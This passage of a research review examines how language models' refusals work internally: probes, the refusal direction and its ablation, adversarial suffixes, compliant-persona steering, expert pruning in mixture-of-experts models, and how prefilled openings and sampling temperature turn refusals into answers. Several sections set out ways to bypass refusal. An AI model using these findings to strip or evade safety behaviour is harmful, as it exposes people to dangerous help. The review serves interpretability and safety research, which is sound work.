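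| Position | last token of the prompt | every token of the request and answer |
| Instrument | linear probe, trained to predict refusal | verbalizer not trained on refusals, plus a judge |
| Models | seven | one |
| Cases | 500 prompts per model, plus 1,000 for training | 20 unsafe and 20 benign requests |
| Refusal visible before the answer | AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996 | 5 of 14 refusals |

Token position may explain part of the gap. The probe reads the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. Most of the tokens the verbalizer described come earlier, in the request itself, where the harm signal would be more prominent.

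The instruments are also trained for different goals. A probe trained on refusals gives weight to whatever predicts them, even if it is a small part of the vector. A verbalizer is rewarded for helping to rebuild the whole vector, so it can leave out a small refusal component and lose little reward. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which a verbalizer's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same vectors better.

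The medical study was also too small to rule out an early refusal signal. It compared refused and answered requests while the model was reading them and found a p-value of 0.26, which matches counts of 5 out of 14 and 0 out of 6. Those proportions point towards an early signal, but with so few cases a real difference of that size would often not be statistically significant.

Both studies used greedy decoding, so chance played no part in what the model wrote. In that sense, the vectors at the end of the prompt already determined whether Gemma would refuse, even if no instrument could read the outcome from them. The medical study shows when refusal becomes visible in the descriptions, which may be after the outcome is fixed.

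A direct test would be to train a probe at the last prompt token of Gemma-3-27B and check whether it separates the unsafe requests the model refuses from those it answers. All the requests would be unsafe, so the probe could not succeed by detecting harm alone. The test would need many more than six answered requests.

### Decodable does not mean used

As Harding's use criterion implies, even an accurate probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies harm in the test data. Researchers can check for this in several ways, and harm probes often do poorly on these checks.

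One way to check a probe is a control task, which trains the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. If it does just as well on them, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Howard and colleagues trained a probe to tell ten categories of harm apart in Qwen2.5-7B, and it reached an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.497, or chance, on shuffled labels. But a probe on the first block already scored 0.903, so most of the information was available after very little processing. The shuffled labels rule out luck, but the probe may still mostly recognise vocabulary.

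A stricter control can considerably change the result of a probing experiment. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested whether a probe could read the content of prompts written in various encodings. The probe appeared to work for fourteen encodings when compared with shuffled labels, but for only two when compared with cases that were impossible to decode.

Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs harmless questions containing alarming words with harmful questions that use the same words. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the text, so they detected more than individual words. On prompts from other sources, the difference was 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also incorrectly flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

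New kinds of data are an even harder test for probes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but often less than 50% accurate on unfamiliar harmful prompts. One probe on Gemma-3-27B fell from 99.4% to 0%, classifying every harmful prompt in the new set as benign.

To find out what their probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept the sentence structure. For example, a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still classified most of these harmless prompts as malicious. When the researchers rephrased these prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently relied on the phrasing of harmful requests in the training data.

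More recent tests had better results. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 collections of prompts and three open models, and tested each probe on a collection not used to train it. On two of the harder collections, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs of about 0.80, which rose to about 0.90 when the researchers added an instruction to classify the input. The instruction worked about as well when the categories were "A" and "B", so David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect true harmfulness. Some of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results may come from the measure, because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the classification threshold.

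The near-perfect refusal predictions may be partly due to easy test data. Howard and colleagues measured them on prompts from WildJailbreak. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), harm probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, of 99% on WildJailbreak but only 83% and 84% on two other benchmarks. Detecting harm is a different task from predicting refusal, but WildJailbreak may be unusually easy for both.

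Even a probe that passed all these tests and did detect harmfulness could be detecting the model's knowledge about the world instead of a rule about what to answer. Tsatsos trained the probes on base models, before any chat training, and the probes worked about as well on the chat models made from those base models. A harm signal therefore doesn't depend on safety training. It can also outlast the refusals that safety training produces. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the signal hardly changed.

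The same applies to the six unsafe medical requests that Gemma answered. Gemma may have had a rule against answering them that was too weak to stop it. Or it may have registered that fabricating trial data is wrong, as any model trained on enough human writing might, without having learned to refuse to help with it. Only a test of the influence claim could show which explanation is right.

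## What the decision to refuse depends on inside the model

Most experiments that test the influence claim change a model's vectors along the refusal direction. In many open models, refusal depends on this direction. It is less clear what the direction represents, and the information that feeds into it seems to vary between models.

### Finding and testing the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, introduced the usual way of finding the direction. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, recorded the residual-stream vector h at the control tokens after each instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

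d = mean(h for harmful instructions) − mean(h for harmless instructions)

r = d / ‖d‖

Dividing d by its length, ‖d‖, gives the refusal direction r, which has a length of one. The projection r·h measures how far a request lies along this direction. It is the sum of the products of each number in r and the corresponding number in h.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers (real ones have thousands), and the averages were (5, 4) for harmful instructions and (2, 0) for harmless ones. The difference d is then (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector r is (0.6, 0.8). The projection onto r is 6.2 for the harmful average and 1.2 for the harmless one. A new request at (4, 1) has a projection of 3.2, which is closer to the harmless average.

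Although r is called the refusal direction, it comes from comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones, not refused ones with answered ones. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions, so both comparisons would give similar results, and r could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this and use the name only to describe the direction's effect. Each combination of layer and control token gives a different candidate for r, and they chose the one that changed refusals most reliably while changing little else.

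The researchers then tested whether refusal depends on the projection in 13 chat models from five families. When they held the projection at zero, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful instructions. Adding the direction, which raises the projection, made the models begin to refuse harmless instructions. Google's Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

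The yoga refusal has two possible explanations. The direction may have triggered a refusal and the model then made up a reason for it, or the direction may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous. Zhao and colleagues' test with the cake request weakly favours the first explanation.

Suppressing the direction left most other abilities intact, as Harding's use criterion requires. Llama-3-70B's score on a broad test of knowledge barely changed, from 79.9% to 79.8%, but its score on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and stereotypes, fell from 61.8% to 59.5%.

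Llama-2-7B seems to have had another way of refusing. Its usual system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, contains explicit safety guidelines. Suppressing the direction led to harmful answers for 79.9% of a standard set of harmful requests without this prompt, but only 22.6% with it. The model may have been following the written guidelines, which would be closer to applying a rule than anything else in these experiments. But Arditi and colleagues found that the prompt's content did not fully explain the difference.

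Appending a particular nonsense string to harmful requests gets Qwen-1.8B to answer them. Across 128 harmful instructions, the string lowered the projection onto the refusal direction to about the level of harmless instructions, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads (components that copy information between token positions) that contribute most to this direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the string.

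According to earlier work, such strings hardly change a model's harm representation. If so, the model still represents the harm but doesn't form a strong refusal signal, as the weak-enforcement reading would predict. The evidence that no strong refusal signal forms comes from one string in one small model.

### How a topic becomes a refusal

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) asked what earlier information determines the projection. They describe refusal in three stages: the early and middle layers assess the request, the middle layers write the result along r, and the later layers turn a strong signal into a refusal.

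To study the first stage, they used three requests that Gemma-2-2B normally answers, among them one for a strategy for hugging a person. They computed the gradient

g = ∂(r·h₁₅) / ∂h₅

where h₁₅ is the vector at the end of the prompt at layer 15 and h₅ is a vector at layer 5. The gradient shows which small change at layer 5 would raise the later projection most. They compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a vector down into a few recognisable parts from a list of thousands.

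For the hugging request, the best match was a feature for sexual content. A question about testing bacteria in a laboratory matched features for death and infectious disease, and one about getting a client to pay for a service matched features for danger and scams. When the researchers added such features to the prompt's vectors, Gemma refused, and its refusals reflected the features added. With the scam feature, Gemma declined to explain how to scam people, though the user had only asked how to get paid.

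These results suggest that many topic-specific signals can trigger one general refusal signal, so the stated reason for a refusal may reveal something about its cause. But Lee, Breck and Arditi wrote the three requests to be close to the border between refusal and compliance, and they chose layer 5 arbitrarily. The model may handle requests far from that border differently.

### The exchange experiment on OLMo-3

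If refusal came from a general understanding of right and wrong, it should depend on the same information as a model's moral judgments. Orion Reblitz-Richardson tested this in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, mainly on OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes versions from many points in training.

These versions show that moral knowledge developed before refusal. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text, OLMo-3 developed directions that separate moral from neutral texts. Their cosine similarity with those in the final pretrained version rose from 0.869 early on to 0.999. Chat training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, with no further change. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its counterpart in the base model, which is above chance but low enough to mean that later training built most of the direction.

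To find out which information affects refusal, Reblitz-Richardson exchanged parts of the model's vectors between matched requests:

1. Take a pair of similar requests, such as one for help with embezzling an employer's funds and one for help with handling those funds honestly.
2. While the model processes one request, replace information that reaches the decision token with the corresponding information from the other. The decision token is a control token just before the answer.
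3. Measure how far the exchange moves the refusal projection. Do the same for a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments.
4. Repeat the exchange, but limit it to the k main directions along which moral and neutral texts differ.

The result is a fraction for each value of k:

R(k) = effect of exchanging k moral directions / effect of exchanging everything

| Moral directions exchanged (k) | R for moral judgment | R for refusal | Refusal predicted by the formula below |
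|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Moral judgment responded more as the exchange included more moral information. Refusal stopped responding after the first few directions. A formula with a single adjustable number, the ceiling of 0.25, fits the refusal results closely:

R_refusal(k) ≈ min(0.25, R_judgment(k))

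Exchanging random directions had almost no effect, while exchanging only the harm direction gave 0.33 for refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm rather than on the broader moral content available to the model.

The second half of this conclusion has better support than the first. The harm direction reproduced only a third of the full effect on refusal, and about three-quarters of the effect lay outside the 16 moral directions. Most of the information that affected refusal therefore remains unidentified, though it may include the topic or wording of the requests.

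The experiment was also small, with 42 pairs, 23 from an original run and 19 from a replication. At k = 16, the 95% confidence interval for refusal runs from 0.13 to 0.41, and the 19 new pairs were inconclusive on their own. The replication did not retest the judgment results, which came from pairs common to all versions of the analysis. On a related measure, the gap between judgment and refusal was 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so it could be zero. Determining whether there is a gap would take about 140 pairs.

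Suppressing the refusal direction lowered OLMo-3's refusal rate from 0.25 to 0 on a set of borderline and harmful requests, but hardly changed its accuracy on moral questions (0.73 compared with 0.75). This result doesn't depend on the exchange experiment, so it makes the separation between refusal and judgment more credible.

A different version of the suppression test removed the direction from the model's vectors at a single layer, and refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100 harmful requests. The removal turned 33 answers into refusals and 17 refusals into answers, all of them coherent. Doing the same with five random directions changed none of the 100 outcomes. The direction evidently mattered for these decisions, but removing it did not consistently prevent refusals.

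In the same test, removing the judgment direction turned 12 answers into refusals and no refusals into answers. Judgment and refusal may therefore be less separate than the exchange experiment suggests. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether moral judgment affects refusal here or whether the judgment direction happens to lie close to whatever triggers refusal.

OLMo-3 is also an unusual model for a study of refusal because it rarely refuses. In a graded series of requests, it refused only about 17% of those with the most harmful intent. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a follow-up, looked at how the same model chooses between actions. It found no sign that the choice depends on the harm signal behind the model's refusals, so its refusals and its choices of action may depend on different signals.

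### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

Reblitz-Richardson ran smaller tests on three other models, and the results differ considerably. The last column of the table shows the effect of suppressing a refusal direction on a new set of harmful requests.

| Model | What refusal seems to depend on | Type of evidence | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | mainly harm, among moral content | exchange | refusal rate from 0.575 to 0 |
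| Llama-3.1-8B | broad moral content | exchange | refusal rate from 0.90 to 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | more than harm, otherwise unresolved | exchange | refusal rate from 1.00 to 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | probably harm | correlation | 4% of refusals became coherent answers |

In Llama, exchanging moral information reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, so the gap found in OLMo-3 disappeared. The harm direction alone gave only 0.59. Suppressing the refusal direction also lowered Llama's moral judgment score from 0.75 to 0.604, while random directions of the same size left it at about 0.747. Refusal and moral judgment therefore seem to share information in Llama that they don't share in OLMo-3.

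Llama's decision to refuse also forms at an earlier layer. At layers 8 to 14, replacing harmful content with harmless content lowered the refusal signal. At layer 16 it no longer did, though adding harmful content still raised the signal. Testing only layer 16 could have wrongly suggested that removing harmful content never affects Llama's refusals.

The Qwen result lies in between. Moral information reproduced 0.54 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to tell whether refusal responded less than judgment did. In GPT-OSS, the refusal and harm directions are similar, but no exchange experiment has shown that one depends on the other. In tests on 17 requests, the model's written reasoning could also move it toward or away from refusing, depending on which side the reasoning argued for.

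The four models' refusals depend on different things, so a finding about OLMo-3 may not hold for another model. The comparison cannot show what causes this difference, because the models come from different developers and differ in size, architecture and training.

### One direction or several

One direction can control refusal, but others may be able to as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for more. They used an optimisation procedure, rather than comparing averages, to find directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and suppressing it had to change the answers to harmful requests but not to harmless ones.

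The search found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones:

C = {λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0}

Here b₁ to b_N are perpendicular directions that form the edges of the cone, and λ are the weights used to combine them. With two edges, the cone is like a quarter of a sheet of paper, and any arrow drawn from the corner across that quarter should affect refusal. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, but as they added dimensions, more of the directions inside the cones had little effect.

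A cone of refusal directions with five edges need not contain five separate mechanisms, because perpendicular directions can still affect each other. If r and v are perpendicular, removing v from a vector h doesn't change r·h at that layer, but later layers may use the component along v to compute the component along r. In Gemma-2-2B, suppressing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

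Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if suppressing one does not change the cosine between the other and the model's vectors at any layer. The researchers found several directions that nearly met this condition and still affected refusal, though each new one was weaker than the last. Suppressing several together had more effect than suppressing one, as expected if the directions belonged to different mechanisms.

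An optimiser can find ways to control a model that play no part in how it normally works. The researchers addressed this by finding input text that reduced activity along one of the independent directions and led the model to answer some harmful requests. Text alone can therefore affect the direction, though such text is not typical. The researchers trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which they had produced with the original refusal direction. This could have made the directions more alike than the model's natural mechanisms are.

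In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. In others, the model lacked an ability or information it needed, for instance because the request was incomplete. The cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly different.

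Adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse more, whether or not the request was harmful. At the main strengths tested, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything, so differences between the directions are hard to see. Joad and colleagues report a similar pattern at weaker strengths, although the non-safety directions took effect more gradually. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which hardly changed the refusal rate.

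The directions differed more in the wording they produced. Safety directions led to refusals that cited harm or illegality. The direction for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion, and a direction for requests that treat the model as a person led to answers stressing that the model isn't human.

The single-direction account of refusal is incomplete. With the safety direction suppressed, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the non-safety requests. But a direction averaged over all 11 categories affected refusals of every kind. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features shared by many categories and a larger set specific to one or a few.

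Several sources of refusal can feed a common component, and an experimenter who manipulates that component will see something like a single switch. This makes the dispute smaller than it first appears. The common component may be active both when a model can't open an attached file and when it won't describe a crime, so a strong refusal signal isn't proof of a prohibition.

### When a persona blocks refusal

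Even a strong refusal signal may have no effect if something in the later layers interferes. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) produced such interference by adding a direction for a compliant persona to the vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On 313 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6% for Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% for Qwen.

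The persona direction pointed only partly against the refusal direction (the cosine was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where −1 would mean complete opposites), so it did not simply cancel the refusal direction. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14 of Llama did not restore refusals, but adding it at layer 22 raised the refusal rate to 42.8%, and adding it at layers 22 and 24 together raised the rate to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal but the persona stops it from producing a refusal.

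Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, but this mostly undid the intervention, which had added the direction at that same layer. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect because the persona had not yet been added. The result at layer 22 is more informative. Removing the persona there, after the model had processed it for two layers, still restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%.

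This is one of the closest matches to the weak-enforcement reading, since the signal seems to form and then fail to reach the output. Many of the outputs also seemed to fit that reading. Only 42% of Llama's answers clearly bypassed the refusal, while 56% were incoherent or gave away only some of the harmful information. But large artificial changes to a model's vectors can cause incoherence by themselves, and 26% of Qwen's answers already fell into this mixed class before the researchers added anything. Answers also stopped at 150 tokens, so the researchers would have missed any later refusals.

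The experiment shows that adding a particular persona can block refusal, but not that refusal depends on the ordinary assistant persona. The compliant persona was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the default assistant, with a cosine of 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. The persona prompts that Chua and colleagues studied seem to work differently, because they weakened the refusal signal itself.

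### A cost-saving change that weakened refusal

All the interventions so far targeted refusal or something close to it. A change made for other reasons is a better guide to how models work in practice. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, studied such a change in mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small subnetworks, or experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A layer's output includes a weighted sum of what the chosen experts compute:

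y = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_k f_k(x)

Companies can save computing time by running fewer experts per token. The researchers ran nine models with about two-thirds of the usual number and gave them 472 harmful requests, each with an instruction not to refuse. The share of harmful answers rose by 18.4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE (from 46.6% to 65.0%), 9.5 points in OLMoE and 6.6 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The other six models showed no significant rise at this setting, and two of them became safer. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 1.8 points, so the usual checks would not have detected the problem.

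Unlike some models, the three affected models do not scale up the remaining weights to keep the total the same when they drop an expert, so the experts' combined contribution shrinks. This reduction alone increased harmful answers in all three.

The damage happened early. Of the 101 answers that became harmful in Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 already differed from the original at the first token. The smaller number of experts had moved the vector at the end of the prompt along the refusal direction, towards the harmless side. To test whether this shift mattered, Potraghloo and colleagues put the vector back in its original position along r and left everything else as it was. If p is the original projection, the corrected vector is

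h′ = h + (p − r·h)r

Because r has length one, the projection of h′ onto r is exactly p. The correction removed 97% of the increase in harmful answers that arose at the first token in Qwen1.5-MoE, and 71% in OLMoE. Corrections along random directions did not help. In the reverse test, imposing the same shift on the original models reproduced 100% of the increase in Qwen1.5-MoE and 75% in OLMoE.

These results are strong evidence for the influence claim. Nobody designed the change to affect refusal, yet it acted almost entirely through the refusal direction in one model and largely through it in another. The correction resembles the test for misrepresentation Harding's criteria require, since restoring the right value restored the right output. The results also support the idea that enforcement can be literally weak, because a small shift in the projection was enough to turn a refusal into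 an answer when the prompt already discouraged refusal. On requests without the added instruction, Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change.

In the study, human annotators found that weakening refusal in Qwen1.5-MoE raised the rate of clearly harmful answers by 13.6 points, or 17.0 points when partial compliance was included. Most of the increase was therefore full compliance, with a smaller share of partial answers. That fits the assumption in the padlock example that a model with a weak rule would mostly refuse or mostly answer.

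The finding does not extend to DeepSeek-MoE-16B. This model showed an increase only when the researchers removed more experts, and the first token did not account for it.

### A rule, or a gate that harm sets off

The model seems to refuse when an internal signal passes a threshold. This explanation fits the evidence better than a rule about prohibited requests does.

These experiments leave open whether the signal also represents a rule, because none of them tested requests that look harmless but are prohibited. Most computed r by comparing harmful with harmless instructions, so harm was part of how the direction was defined.

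What the decision to refuse depends on probably varies by model. OLMo-3 comes closest to having a refusal mechanism triggered by harm, although most of what moves its refusal signal is still unknown. Llama's refusals draw on broader moral content, which is consistent with a rule about wrongdoing but doesn't establish that the model has one. No single direction accounts for refusal in GPT-OSS.

The OLMo-3 results make it more plausible that Gemma had no rule against the six unsafe medical requests it answered, since a model can contain moral information that affects its judgments but has little effect on its refusals. Strengthening Gemma's safety concerns and checking whether it then refused the requests would help settle this.

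A test for rules would need a prohibition unrelated to harm, such as the bank's ban on discussing mortgage rates. Researchers could suppress the ordinary refusal direction and see whether the assistant still declined to discuss the rates. If it did, it would have a way of following rules that doesn't depend on the harm-based direction. Llama-2's behaviour under its written safety guidelines is slight evidence for this, but those guidelines were also about harm.

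## How opening words and random sampling shape a refusal

Because each token a model writes becomes part of its input, an unlikely first word can lead to an answer the model would rarely give. Ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, so one random choice there can turn a refusal into an answer, or a blunt refusal into a hesitant one.

### Where safety training changes an answer

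In 2024, Qi and colleagues measured how much safety training had changed the model's predictions at each position in an answer. They took 330 harmful instructions and paired each with a harmful answer from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position, they compared the next-token probabilities of a chat model with those of its base model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL(aligned ‖ base) = Σ_v P_aligned(v) · ln[P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)]

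The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the request and the answer so far. The divergence is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the chat model gives a refusing word a probability of 90% while the base model gives it 10%. The divergence is then 1.76. If the base model instead gives it 80%, the divergence is 0.04.

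Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of Llama and Gemma chat models with those of models with no safety training. In both cases, the predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on, and they were close once an answer was well into harmful content. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the number of supplied tokens increased.

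Refusals depend on their openings in a similar way. The base models of Llama-2 and Gemma-7B both tended to continue safely after a refusal opening, and a more explicit opening made harmful answers less common. Gemma-7B's base model gave harmful answers to 85.4% of the instructions when it could start however it liked, 14.1% when it had to start with "I apologize", and 1.0% when it had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore produce a complete refusal just by making the opening more probable.

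For the same reason, a long refusal is hardly better evidence that a model has learned a rule than a short one. Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal to explain how to break into a house is 325 tokens long, but a base model could probably have written something similar after the opening words "I cannot fulfill your request".

### Why the effect stays near the start

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons for this concentration. First, people who write example answers for training rarely write ones that start giving harmful instructions and then refuse, so the training data contains few refusals that start late. Second, reinforcement learning rewards the model only for answers it generates itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises the text that would follow one.

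Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, add that developers limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, to keep it useful. Changing a few early tokens is a way to get refusals within that limit because it requires little change to the model.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. When a model learns to imitate an example, the training signal on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.01, the signal is 0.99. If a later word already has a probability of 0.9 because it follows naturally from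 the opening, the signal is only 0.1.

Lyu and colleagues prove a more general result. If the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its probabilities at those positions is smaller than

C · √(2ε)

where C is a constant. The gradient measures how strongly a small change to the model's weights would affect these probabilities. To check the assumption, the researchers gave two base models 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. With ε at 0.5 the limit is C, which is no real restriction. The measurements therefore support the general idea that later tokens have less to teach the model, but the idealised proof doesn't establish how strong the effect is in practice. Lyu and colleagues also describe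 the match as a loose one.

### How uniform the openings are

A model's refusals often begin with the same words. Howard and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, under greedy decoding, refused 91 of the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and began 87 of those refusals with "I'm sorry, but I". Gu and colleagues tried 50 harmful requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and every refusal began with "I". An early Gemma chat model began 96.7% of its answers to Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions with "I am unable".

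Gu and colleagues used this uniformity to defend against jailbreaks. They recorded the first tokens of a model's refusals, made the model start every answer with one of them, and let it write the rest normally. This substantially reduced harmful answers across four models and eight kinds of jailbreak, while the models still gave useful answers to harmless questions. For Llama-2 the token is usually "I", which isn't a refusal in itself. It probably helps by preventing the answer from starting with "Sure".

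### What later work confirmed and changed

The same concentration may occur in diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports that refusals appeared in the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions. The position result is weak evidence because the researchers looked for standard refusal openings, which are at the start by definition. The step result is more informative because these models can fill in later words first.

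A base model and a chat model can assign different probabilities to a token for reasons unrelated to safety. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) examined tokens to which a base model assigned a higher probability than a chat model did. These tokens were more common after harmful prompts with adversarial openings than after harmless prompts, which suggests that training had left more of the base model's tendencies in place after the harmful prompts. But the most frequent ones were punctuation and formatting, not harmful words. The two models also came from different releases, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3, so safety training may not explain all the differences between them.

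Newer training methods can spread the effect further into the answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety, and reports that its divergence from the base model stays high throughout answers to safety-related requests. The divergence is low for general requests, so the method did more than change the model's overall style. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the conversation before deciding whether to answer. The divergence from training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Shallow refusals therefore seem to result from common training methods rather than from a limit on what language models can learn.

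If a model's safety training is shallow, the weak-enforcement reading is partly right, because the training has little effect after an answer's opening words. But this is true of the model's answers in general, so it doesn't show that a particular request only just triggered a refusal. The model may still be almost certain to begin its answer to that request with a refusal.

### A two-outcome example

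A simplified example shows how much can depend on chance. Suppose an answer can start with either a refusal or an offer of help, and this choice settles the rest. If the refusal's logit is 3 higher, the probability of refusing at temperature T is

P(refuse) = σ(3/T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3/T))

| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that one answer refuses | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Probability that at least one of ten answers does not refuse | 38% | 87% |

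The second row is 1 − P(refuse)^10. The model and the request are the same in both columns, and with greedy decoding the model would refuse every time. But someone who tried the request ten times at temperature 2 would probably get help at least once and might conclude that the rule was weak.

This example reduces an answer to one token, but real answers have many. A first token such as "I" can begin either kind of answer, many different words can express a refusal, and the model can still switch to the other kind of answer partway through.

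### How often refusals survive sampling

Howard and colleagues measured the effect of random sampling on refusals in seven models. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they drew ten new answers at each of three temperatures and had three other models vote on whether each answer was a refusal. At temperature 2, 91.9% of the answers on average were still coherent refusals, but between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced a coherent non-refusal at least once in ten tries. At temperature 1, the range was 3.2% to 17.2%.

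Even the highest of these figures is far below the 87% in the two-outcome example. One reason is that all seven models also used truncation, which discards the least probable tokens before the software picks one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the software kept the most probable tokens, stopping once they made up 80% of the probability. In the example, this setting would remove the helpful opening, because the refusal alone has a probability of 82% even at temperature 2.

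Truncation can be necessary to get readable text at high temperatures. With Llama-3.1-8B's default settings, 99.97% of answers at temperature 2 were incoherent, so Howard and colleagues switched that model to a stricter truncation method. Their results therefore apply to particular combinations of temperature and truncation settings, and other combinations could produce more or fewer failures.

The failures also clustered on certain prompts. At temperature 2, 6.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to harmful prompts were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt had carried that risk, about 47% would have failed at least once in ten tries. The actual figure, from a slightly larger set that included some harmless prompts, was 25%. Most prompts therefore had a below-average risk, while a minority failed repeatedly.

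### Softer wording through chance

Temperature changed the wording of refusals much more than their frequency. At each temperature, Howard and colleagues classified 10,190 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, ten for each of 1,019 harmful prompts that the model had refused under greedy decoding.

| Type of answer | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock opening, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
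| Refusal with a softer set phrase, such as "I must emphasize" | 12.9% | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Acknowledgement followed by a refusal, such as "I understand … but I" | 3.7% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Refusal in other words, such as "I would advise against" | 6.5% | 9.2% | 18.5% |
| Coherent answer that does not refuse | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Incoherent or unclassifiable answer | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

When the temperature rose from 1 to 2, stock openings fell by 25 percentage points, but coherent non-refusals rose by only about 2 points. Softer or less standard refusals made up most of the difference. A user who saw only the answers at temperature 2 might think the model had learned its rules less firmly, although its weights and the prompts were the same.

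For a given prompt, the model's state before it answers is the same at every temperature, apart from rounding errors, so that state can't explain these differences. A probe at the last prompt token would give the same score whether the model went on to refuse bluntly, refuse hesitantly or help.

The model's internal states diverge once it starts writing. Howard and colleagues studied 91 harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused with a standard opening under greedy decoding. At temperature 2, 57% of the answers repeated the first four tokens of the greedy answer, 19% opened with a different phrase from a list of known refusal phrases, and 24% matched nothing on the list. A feature associated with refusal was active at 56% of the first four positions in answers that repeated the greedy opening, but at only 26% in those that opened with a different refusal phrase.

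The softer wording may have lowered the feature's activity, rather than resulting from a weaker rule. The feature also responds to refusal-style wording, and by then the model's input included its own words.

Some of the softer refusals may not be refusals. Three of the researchers labelled 50 answers by hand, half of which the voting models had classified as refusals. A majority of the three disagreed with 5 of the 25 refusal classifications and none of the 25 non-refusal classifications. If similar errors affected the softer categories, the true increase in non-refusals would be somewhat larger than the table shows.

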